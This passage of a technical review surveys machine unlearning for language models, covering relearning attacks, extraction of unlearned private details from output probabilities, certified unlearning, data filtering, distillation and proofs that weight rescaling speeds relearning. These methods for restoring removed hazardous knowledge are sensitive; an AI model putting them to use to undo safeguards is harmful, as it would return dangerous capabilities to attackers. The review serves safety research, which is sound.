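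In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text on a closely related topic was best at bringing back forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this result to dataset size, because larger datasets gave the models more updates. When they equalised the number of updates and compared the best result from each run, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" placeholder text worked about as well as text about the books.

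Yoon and colleagues argue that when further training restores unlearned facts, the form of the training sentences matters more than their topic. They had models unlearn ten TOFU authors and then asked for each author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They retrained the models on one of two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same authors, and the second asked for the full names of different authors. After a certain amount of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the names, but the second restored them within a few updates.

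This is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights. The questions about different authors contained nothing about the forgotten authors, so they could not have taught the model those names. The set that failed did contain the names, for example in a sentence giving the author's city of birth.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests how unrelated training can undo unlearning. In small networks with interpretable weights, fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the weights almost entirely along the same line as unlearning had, reversing the unlearning's effects.

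As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set into many different sentence forms before unlearning. This greatly reduced recovery of the names, but preventing one method of recovery doesn't prove that the names are no longer in the weights.

### Recovering private information without fine-tuning

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered unlearned facts without retraining. They taught two language models the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details. They looked for traces of the details in the probabilities that the unlearned models gave to possible answers.

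One model produced only nonsense when asked for the forgotten postcodes, but its probabilities revealed up to 97% of their characters. The experiment covered only five people's postcodes. The same procedure scored around chance on a control model that had never seen the forgotten details.

Several of these methods make the correct answer less likely, and they can make it so unlikely that it stands out. The model that always picks the letter after the correct one has the same problem. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know". That model's error score on birth years was 0.82 when the team asked directly, but only 0.03 when they considered just the valid years.

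These results also cast some doubt on whether unlearning removed the fine-tuned birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment, as it seemed to. Gradient difference did well there, but Hu, Tian and colleagues recovered information about all four kinds of detail after unlearning with it. The models and datasets were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the retraining test may have missed information that another kind of attack would have found.

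### Changing only what is specific to a fact

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* offers an explanation for why unlearning is usually easy to reverse. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" either by losing that fact or by losing something more general, such as what "capital" means. In a small Llama model, an unlearning update for the fact about Paris also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly by the paper's measure. Training on other capitals could then restore the general knowledge and, with it, the answer "Paris".

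CIR tries to leave the general part alone. The usual update to a weight matrix is proportional to g aᵀ, where a is the vector entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. CIR first removes from both vectors whatever is common across the forget text. For a, the calculation is

a′ = a − (a · m) m

a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · v_k) v_k

Here m is the unit vector in the direction of the average, and the v_k are the directions in which the vectors vary most. The sum covers 24 directions for a and 36 for g. The remainder is mostly specific to the fact. The training objective is to make the outputs of certain layers perpendicular to their original values, and training stops when the prediction loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

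The paper tests CIR on Llama-3.1-8B by retraining the model on some facts and measuring its accuracy on others. It reports that, after retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best competing method on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mostly because the competing methods lowered accuracy so little. A fall from about 64% to chance is 39 points, so a ratio of 80 means the competitor lowered accuracy by only about half a point. The biology test also had only about 22 held-out questions.

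Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran a similar test and give the scores themselves. They also added their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), to CIR. General knowledge in the table is the score of the model that unlearned biology:

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | General knowledge |
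|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| CIR's objective alone | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 58.7% |
| CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 64.8% |
| CIR with MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.5% |

CIR did much better than RMU after retraining and hardly affected general knowledge. Most of its advantage comes from removing the common directions, since the same objective without that step let biology accuracy return to 58.8%. By Fano's inequality, RMU's 49.8% accuracy implies that at least about 0.2 bits of information remain per biology question, if the four answers are equally likely and the supplied facts don't help. For CIR, the minimum is only about 0.01 bits, but the true amount could be larger.

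The remaining accuracy on cybersecurity may not all come from leftover knowledge. The CIR paper found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven questions. The model may therefore have learned to guess better. Retraining a model that never knew the facts would help settle this.

MCU starts from a similar explanation. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes hidden states along the few directions in which they vary most, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change along these directions. They derive an approximate formula for the fraction reversed after t updates:

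fraction reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

Here c is a constant and σ² is the variance along the direction. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, reversing the same fraction of the change takes a hundred times as many updates. MCU therefore aims its changes at directions with low variance. The formula implies that enough updates would reverse these changes too, although Xiao and colleagues also argue that the updates along such directions largely cancel out. A method whose changes are slow to reverse could pass a retraining test of limited length even though the model still contains the knowledge.

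The retraining test may also miss information if a method hides each fact separately, and CIR is designed to make changes that are specific to each fact. CIR's good results are therefore weaker evidence of removal than the same results would be for a method that acts on a whole topic at once. This concern is somewhat reduced because the test still worked on Deeb and Roger's model, which had learned to hide certain people's birthdays and not others'.

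The paper estimates that, to give real protection, CIR would also have to remove orders of magnitude more facts than it did in the experiments, which started from 144 questions on biology and 203 on cybersecurity. It may also have to remove those facts in several languages. By the paper's measure, an ordinary unlearning update for the English sentence about Paris was only 4% as strong for the same fact in Portuguese.

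### Excess description length

The amount of training data needed to restore an ability is another clue to whether the model still had it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures this amount in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of training questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, using a code based on the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so less probable answers take more bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way.

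The total cost of the n answers is the sum of the model's losses on each one just before it trains on it. Some of that cost would remain even with the fully trained model, so Donoway and colleagues subtract it. The difference is the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The term ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on the i-th answer for the model trained on all the previous ones. L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source. If the answers are random and can't be predicted from one another, training doesn't help with new examples, and the EDL is about zero.

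Take two models that both give each option a probability of 25% on 100 four-option questions. The first knows every answer but not which letters the answer key uses, since the key may shift all the letters by zero, one, two or three places. Its first training example costs 2 bits and reveals the shift, after which it gets everything right. The second model knows none of the answers and has to learn each one separately. If training and test questions are random draws from the same 100, a fraction q = 0.99ⁿ of the questions is on average still unseen after n examples. The total cost is then 200(1 − q) bits and the test loss is 2q bits, so

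EDL = 200(1 − q) − 2nq

| Training examples | Latent ability: test loss | Latent ability: EDL | New ability: test loss | New ability: EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1.98 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 100 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0.73 bits | 54 bits |
| 500 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0.01 bits | 192 bits |

Both models start with the same score and can end with nearly the same one, but the second has to absorb about a hundred times as much information. A low EDL indicates a latent ability only when it comes with a large improvement, since the second model's EDL is also low after a single example.

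Donoway and colleagues overstate how much a yes-or-no label can reveal on average. They say that the label can have a mutual information of log₂ m bits with the correct rule among m candidates, even when m is large. But mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is at most 1 bit. Suppose that one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the others predict "no". A "yes" then gives 3 bits of information, but it occurs only one time in eight, and the average over both answers is about 0.54 bits.

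*Bits That Count*, the empirical companion paper, finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring it out. In one experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe, teaching a model multiplication in one notation reduced the information it later needed to multiply in another by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

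*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the targeted performance gap. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, so most of a complex ability that returns this way must already have been in the other weights.

For an unlearned model, a small EDL with a large improvement would strongly suggest that the knowledge is still there. A large EDL is harder to interpret, because a model that writes gibberish after unlearning first has to relearn how to answer a question, which adds bits even if it still has every fact. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the loss on the answers. EDL is also an average over the test questions. Learning something that saves 1 bit on 1% of them improves the average loss by only 0.01 bits, even if that 1% includes questions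 about the most dangerous knowledge.

EDL also depends on the training procedure, so a large value can't certify that knowledge is gone. Suppose a model stores the answers to the 100 questions with each letter shifted by a different amount, and a formula generates all the shifts from a 20-bit key. Ordinary fine-tuning might have to learn every shift separately, which would take about 200 bits, the same as for a model that knows nothing. But someone who knew the formula could try all roughly one million keys against a dozen known answers, find the right key, and decode the other 88 answers.

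## Equivalence to a model that never saw the data

No test on a finished model can show that its weights are free of information from the forget set. A developer could instead try to prove that the unlearning procedure produces the same kind of model as training without the forget set would have.

Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so even two runs on the same data end with different weights. The comparison therefore has to be between probability distributions. Let U be the unlearned model and R a reference model whose training never used the forget set. An unlearning procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set M of possible models,

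Pr[U in M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R in M] + δ

Pr[R in M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U in M] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. Retraining from scratch achieves this. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a property that the reference model has 1% of the time can occur in the unlearned model at most about 2.7% of the time.

The definition adapts differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people. A calculation is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) explains that unlearning treats the forget set as the private record and the retain set as public. The paper allows some freedom in choosing R, but for the most part R is a model that trained on the retain set and then went through the same unlearning steps as U.

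Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an observer receives U or R. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, the observer can identify the model correctly at most 73% of the time, and the weights contain at most 0.16 bits of information about the toss. With ε = 0.1, the limits are 52.5% and about 0.002 bits.

### Protection against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can't weaken this guarantee. Take any attack on the released weights and fix its random choices in advance. The attack then succeeds from some starting weights and fails from others. The weights from which it succeeds form a set M, so the definition applies to them, and averaging over the random choices gives

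Pr[attack on U succeeds] ≤ e^ε · Pr[attack on R succeeds] + δ

In differential privacy, this property is known as post-processing. It holds for any optimiser and any number of updates, even if the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set itself. Suppose an attacker with those documents could restore the reference model's knowledge within 1,000 updates only 1% of the time. With ε = 1, the same attack would work on the unlearned model at most 2.7% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the attacker has no copy of the model from before unlearning, since that copy would make the attack unnecessary.

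Erasing a variable from hidden states offers no such protection. But even (ε, δ)-unlearning only extends the reference model's minimum recovery time to the unlearned model, with slightly less confidence. It doesn't establish a minimum itself, so if the reference model relearns virology in 50 updates, the unlearned model may too.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues prove the guarantee for neural networks by adding noise while they fine-tune on the retain set. One version of their method works as follows:

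1. If the vector of all the model's weights, x, is longer than a limit C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Compute the gradient g on some retain data, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Replace x with x − γ(g + λx) + noise, where γ is the learning rate and λ controls how strongly each update shrinks the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T updates, then fine-tune on the retain set in the ordinary way.

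If λ is zero, the noise on each weight needs a variance of

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The proof compares two runs of these steps, one starting from the original model and one from a model trained without the forget set. After step 1, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Because the gradients are clipped in both runs, they can add at most 2C₁γ to that distance in each update. Enough noise makes it hard to tell which starting point a model came from. The last step needs no noise because it is post-processing.

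Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't require the loss to be convex or smooth, and it works however the developer trained the original model. But the noisy phase must use plain gradient descent, without the running averages of past gradients that most optimisers keep.

The main difficulty is the amount of noise. A simpler method clips the weights and adds all the noise at once, with a variance of 8C₀² ln(1.25/δ)/ε². With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 9.7 times C₀, the maximum length of the whole weight vector. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector would be about 1,400 times as long as the weight vector. Spreading the noise over many updates means that less is added each time, and training can repair the damage along the way.

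Koloskova and colleagues tested their method on a network with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and one with 20,000 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random tenth of the data. The table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Target accuracy | Retraining from scratch | All noise at once | Noisy fine-tuning |
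|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The noisy phase destroyed the model's accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining within about one pass over the data. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information survived from the original model, but their settings make that doubtful. In the CIFAR-10 run they describe in detail, γλ is 0.5, so every noisy update halves the weights. After 30 updates, the original weights have shrunk to about a billionth of their size, and any other trace of them could only come through the clipped gradients.

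The theorem also suggests that much of the saving may come from a noisy phase that happens to leave the network in a good state for training. The required noise depends on the clipping limits and not on the forget set, so it has to hide the difference between the original model and any other starting point, including random weights. If the unlearned model nearly always reaches 40% accuracy after ten passes, a random network put through the same steps must do so at least 37% of the time.

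The advantage was also smaller with a larger network. The team took ResNet-18, an image model trained on public photographs, froze most of it and applied unlearning only to three new layers at the end. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. They could certify the whole model because the frozen part had never been trained on the forget set. A language model developer usually can't rely on this, because hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining.

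*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes an attempt to detect leaks from another version of the method, which clips the weights after every update. The measured lower bound on ε stayed near zero throughout the noisy phase, as the theorem predicts. Such an audit can catch mistakes in the proof or the code, but the certificate doesn't depend on it. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), a follow-up on limiting the damage from noise, likewise defines "certified" as closeness to the reference distribution rather than passing an audit.

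Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as models grow. Another obstacle is that its updates don't use the forget set. *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that methods of this kind are less efficient than retraining when the developer wants a very low error. The paper's method uses the forget set and, at very low error, provably beats methods that don't. But the proof requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, and neural networks don't have such losses.

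### What the reference model knows

Even with ε and δ at zero, the unlearned model can answer any question the reference model can. Suppose the forget set contains every document that states the capital of Australia, but the retain set includes the fact that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra. The reference model can probably still name the capital, so a perfectly unlearned model could too. The same problem arises if a model can derive a dangerous synthesis from the ordinary chemistry it retains.

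The definition also assumes that the forget set is part of the training data. For hazardous knowledge, the forget set is usually a collection of examples that someone compiled after training. Koloskova and colleagues therefore limit their claims to removing particular training examples and treat removing whole topics as a separate problem.

A developer could put every related document in the forget set, but many guarantees cover one document at a time. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) notes that the theorems behind two older methods cover requests to remove one record, or a fixed number of records. Extending a per-document guarantee to k documents means removing them one by one, and each removal multiplies the probabilities by up to e^ε. According to the rule that Koloskova and colleagues give, the result is

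ε becomes kε, and δ becomes k · e^(kε) · δ

For one document, ε = 0.1 is a strong guarantee, since it changes probabilities by at most about 11%. For 100 documents, probabilities can change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An attack with a 1 in 22,000 chance of working on the reference model could be certain to work on the unlearned one. A δ of 10⁻⁵ for one document becomes about 22 for 100 documents, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out, because no probability exceeds 1.

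WMDP's forget set for biology has 24,453 papers, so keeping the total ε at 1 would require an ε of about 0.00004 for each paper. Training with differential privacy could in principle provide this, but the standard deviation of the noise grows at least in proportion to the number of documents. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a model trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with a total ε of 50. Noisy fine-tuning avoids the growing exponent because it covers the whole forget set at once, with enough noise to hide almost everything the model has learned.

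### Filtering the training data

A developer who can afford to retrain a model can build the reference model directly and needs no noise. *Deep Ignorance* describes this approach for biology, with 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens after documents related to biological threats were removed.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from papers in WMDP's forget set. Documents with at least two of these terms go to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so the complete filter adds less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document that the first stage flags, which was 8.4% of the documents in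 the main phase of training.

The team used two versions of the WMDP biology test. One was the set of 868 questions that models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and showed the model one answer at a time, so that it couldn't compare the options. Guessing scores about 25% on either. The last column gives a general knowledge score:

| Filter | Multiple choice | One answer at a time | General knowledge |
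|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When they couldn't compare answer options, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. But on multiple choice, the model with the strictest filter kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. It may have learned useful biology from the remaining documents, or it may have guessed well from the wording. Either way, a model certified as equivalent to this one could still score 35%.

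The team then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's forget set for about 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted this throughout. The earlier post-training defences in the comparison had lasted at most a few hundred updates. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's hidden states when it reads hazardous text. The next section covers other researchers' later reanalysis of the filtered models.

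The attack was small in absolute terms. It used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and the team concedes that an attacker who can run 100 updates could easily run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Their results also cover only the attacks they tried, and a better one might succeed sooner.

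Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. The team had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. No guarantee about a model's weights can rule this out, because the information comes from the prompt. The team points out that an attacker who has found the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. It might add more if it could combine many documents that the attacker doesn't understand.

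The team also trained models on false biology, hoping wrong beliefs would be harder to overwrite than ignorance. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the texts taught them enough about the subject to guess better.

Filtering may also work only for certain kinds of behaviour. Models trained without toxic text don't consistently resist fine-tuning better than other models. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn without any particular fact.

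### Copying a never-trained model

Filtering requires the developer to retrain from scratch, which could be avoided if an existing model could learn to imitate a filtered one. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this under nearly ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and aimed to remove its Korean. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone.

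They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the oracle on both languages. The divergence between the two models' outputs fell almost to zero. As a control, they trained a network with random initial weights to copy the oracle in the same way. They fine-tuned the oracle and both copies on Korean for 500 updates at several learning rates.

The copy that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the copy that started from random weights relearned it about as fast as the oracle. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

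This is some of the clearest evidence that good outputs don't imply the knowledge was removed. The two copies had the same architecture, the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from their initial weights. Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts had pointed to the same conclusion, but it had no reference model for facts learned in pretraining. The result also shows why (ε, δ)-unlearning compares weights, since both copies would have satisfied a definition that compared only outputs on these texts.

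### Distillation

Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues instead took a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning and trained a fresh network to reproduce its outputs. Companies already use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models. The fresh networks relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

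The quality of the teacher affected how well the network that copied it resisted relearning. For arithmetic, the best teacher came from a method that makes the model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. It correctly answered 80% of the problems it was meant to retain and 1.3% of those it was meant to forget. RMU's teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and the network that copied it was less resistant to relearning.

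The data processing inequality helps to explain why distillation works. A fresh network learns about the forgotten material only from the texts used in distillation and the teacher's outputs on them. If S is the forgotten material, then

I(S; new weights) ≤ I(S; texts, teacher's outputs)

The teacher's weights may still contain all the hazardous knowledge, as long as its outputs don't reveal it. This falls short of a certificate because the outputs include a probability for every vocabulary token at every position in the text, and nobody has bounded how much those probabilities reveal together.

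Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the new initial weights to

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβ · N

Here N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. Larger values of α made the model more resistant, but repairing it took longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

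For the test on WMDP, the team used Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters, and set α to 0.25 and β to zero. These settings add no noise and only multiply every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 reverses this, so the first step removes no information, and any removal has to happen during the repair. The inequality for fresh networks doesn't apply, because the new model starts from the old one's weights.

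UNDO still made the model more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.9% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training, compared with 20–35% in the smaller experiments. That is plausible, but they haven't shown that a longer repair would help at this scale.

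The paper's first author was later more pessimistic in a personal post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The post argues that robust unlearning with little compute is probably impossible because the same weights support many of a network's abilities. Removing one ability would therefore require damaging and rebuilding much of the network, and the ability may return during the rebuilding. The post still recommends unlearning before distillation when a company plans to distil a model anyway, since this adds little compute.

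The experiments support this view without proving it. They show that training a model to produce the right outputs isn't enough, but a method could also target the weights or hidden states directly. CIR, which changes only what is specific to a fact, did well when researchers retrained the model on other facts, and it used far less compute than distillation. If that result holds for larger sets of facts, the post's conclusion is too strong.

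### Suppression during pretraining

A filter can't remove everything a model might learn from, so Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They ranked the pages by medical content with a classifier and removed the top fifth of the text.

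The researchers then trained the model against the most medical of the pages they had removed. After every 50 ordinary updates, it took one step of gradient ascent on these pages, which made it worse at predicting them. The optimiser kept separate running averages for the two kinds of update. When both kinds shared the same averages, the model looked much worse at medicine after training, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few updates of an attack. Sharing the averages also harmed the model's performance on biology far more than keeping them separate.

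To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without any filter. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

| Model size | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
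| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over filtering documents grew from a factor of 3 to a factor of 20. General prediction worsened only slightly, but the largest model became somewhat worse at answering biology questions than the one with filtering alone. The trend is encouraging, though it is based on one pretraining run per model, and the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model.

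Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the absolute numbers are small. Two million tokens is 0.01% of the largest model's training data. DETER's lead over filtering single tokens on medical exam questions also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, whereas 0.1 million were enough for recovery in DETER. The main reason is probably the definition of recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer WMDP questions. The smaller models in DETER also had less medical knowledge to catch up on, since even the unfiltered ones had trained on at most about 20 billion tokens. Claims about how much fine-tuning filtering can withstand therefore mean little unless they specify what counts as recovery.

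DETER also produces a model that has seen the data. Its updates use the removed pages, so the model's weights can contain information about them that a filtered model's weights cannot. Even so, teaching the model medicine took 20 times as much text.

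## Why removed information does not bound the time to relearn

Developers filter data and unlearn models partly in the hope that an attacker will then need a lot of training to put the knowledge back. A certificate would guarantee a minimum recovery time τ, the number of updates that an attack needs to reach a stated level of loss. If the certificate relied on mutual information alone, it would be a function B of the information I that remains in the released model, and it would have to satisfy

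B(I) ≤ τ

for every model with that amount of information. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that B(0) can't exceed one update if the attacker is free to choose the step size. That is no protection at all.

### A model that relearns in one update

The proof is a single example. Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer Y be the same as the input. The model has one weight, a, and computes Z = aX. The developer releases it with a = 0. Z is 0 for every input, so I(Y; Z) is zero and no decoder can predict Y from Z better than chance.

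The attacker trains the model on correct examples with squared loss. Because X² is always 1, the loss is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient is −1 at a = 0, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, where the model answers every question correctly.

The example also applies to information in the weights. Suppose the model has a second weight that learns a useful task from safe data, while the weight a stays at its initial value of zero throughout training. The weights are then independent of any harmful dataset, as they would be after perfect filtering, but the attack still takes one update.

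The model learns quickly because its input already contains everything the task requires. It had no hidden knowledge for the attack to recover. Similarly, a language model that has never read about a particular pathogen could learn about it quickly if it has a good knowledge of general biology.

The certificate still fails if the attacker is limited to small steps, because B(0) has to hold for every model with zero information. With a step size of 0.01, the model above takes 230 updates to reduce its loss by 99%, but another model with zero information, which computes Z = 10aX, takes one. Its gradient at a = 0 is −10, so the first update moves a to 0.1, where Z equals X.

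Some models with zero information never relearn at all. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues consider a model with two weights that computes Z = abX. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its gradient is

((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a)

If the developer releases the model at (a, b) = (0, 1), the gradient is (−1, 0). One step of size 1 then leads to (1, 1), which gives perfect answers, so the recovery time is one update. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves and the recovery time is infinite. Z is always 0 in both cases, so both pairs of weights are perfect solutions for an unlearning method that minimises the average of Z².

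The recovery time is infinite only for an attacker who uses gradient descent alone. Anyone who can edit the weights could set b to 1 by hand. Moving both weights to 0.01 would also work, because gradient descent with a step size of 1 would then remove more than 99% of the loss in seven updates.

A similar argument applies to methods such as RMU, which pull hidden states towards a fixed vector. Suppose a layer computes Z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers. Setting W to zero and b to the target vector fits the objective perfectly and makes Z constant, so it carries no information about x. But how much a small change in W changes Z depends only on φ(x), which unlearning has not altered. The layer is therefore just as easy to retrain as it was before unlearning.

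### Rescaling a model without changing its function

Large models have the same weakness as these tiny examples. A transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, compute a "query" vector and a "key" vector at each token with two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K. The rest of the network uses the queries and keys only through their dot products. Multiplying W_Q by a number α and dividing W_K by α leaves every dot product, and therefore every model output, unchanged. The rescaling is reversible, so the weights also keep the same information about the training data.

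Gradient descent, however, now behaves differently. Multiplying a weight by α divides its gradient by α. A given change to the rescaled weight also has only 1/α of the effect that it would have had on the original. In terms of the original weights, the updates become

W_Q ← W_Q − (η/α²) · gradient

W_K ← W_K − (α²η) · gradient

where η is the learning rate. If α is 2, the query weights learn at a quarter of their former speed and the key weights at four times theirs.

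A certificate based on information gives the same value to all these versions of the model, so

B(I) ≤ the smallest τ among all rescaled versions

Such a bound could still be useful if even the fastest version relearned slowly. An attacker can look for a version that relearns quickly, since the rescaling takes one pass over the two matrices and requires no data or training.

The factor of α² applies to plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the factor is closer to α. The rescaling has no effect on other weights' gradients, so it doesn't help an attacker who leaves W_Q and W_K frozen. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues leave open what happens with optimisers designed to be independent of scaling, such as natural gradient descent.

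They tested the effect of scale on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze the model and added a small network for sorting news articles into four topics, with one matrix set to zero so that its output was the same for every article. They then multiplied the matrix before it by a factor s. All versions had identical outputs and no information about the topics, but they took very different times to reach 70% accuracy:

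| Scale s | Median number of updates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.01 | more than 500 |
| 0 | never |

The slow versions aren't really resistant, except at s = 0. Dividing the learning rate by s² reproduces the fastest run exactly, so an attacker who tries several learning rates would soon find one that works.

In a second experiment, the team trained BERT-Tiny, a very small version of BERT, to sort news articles by topic and then made it unlearn two of the four topics. Its accuracy on those two fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The usable information a linear probe could find in its last layer fell from 0.66 to 0.17 bits, slightly less than in a network with random weights. By these measures the unlearning had worked well, and relearning took 252 updates on average over three runs. The team then rescaled the queries and keys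 in one of the unlearned models, which cut its relearning time from 280 updates to 25.

Rescaling did not change the model's outputs or hidden states, so missing information can't explain why the first attack took 280 updates. The effect is large but comes from one run on a very small model. A version of BERT-Tiny that had never learned the news topics needed only 75 updates, which also suggests that unlearning had mostly made the model hard to train. That comparison is less controlled, because this version was also much worse at the two topics that the unlearned model had kept.

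### The order of the training data

Information in the weights can also stay the same while the recovery time changes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show this with a model that has a single weight, which starts at zero, and outputs that weight. The model trains on one harmful example, whose label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and on several safe examples labelled 0. Each safe example shrinks the weight towards zero.

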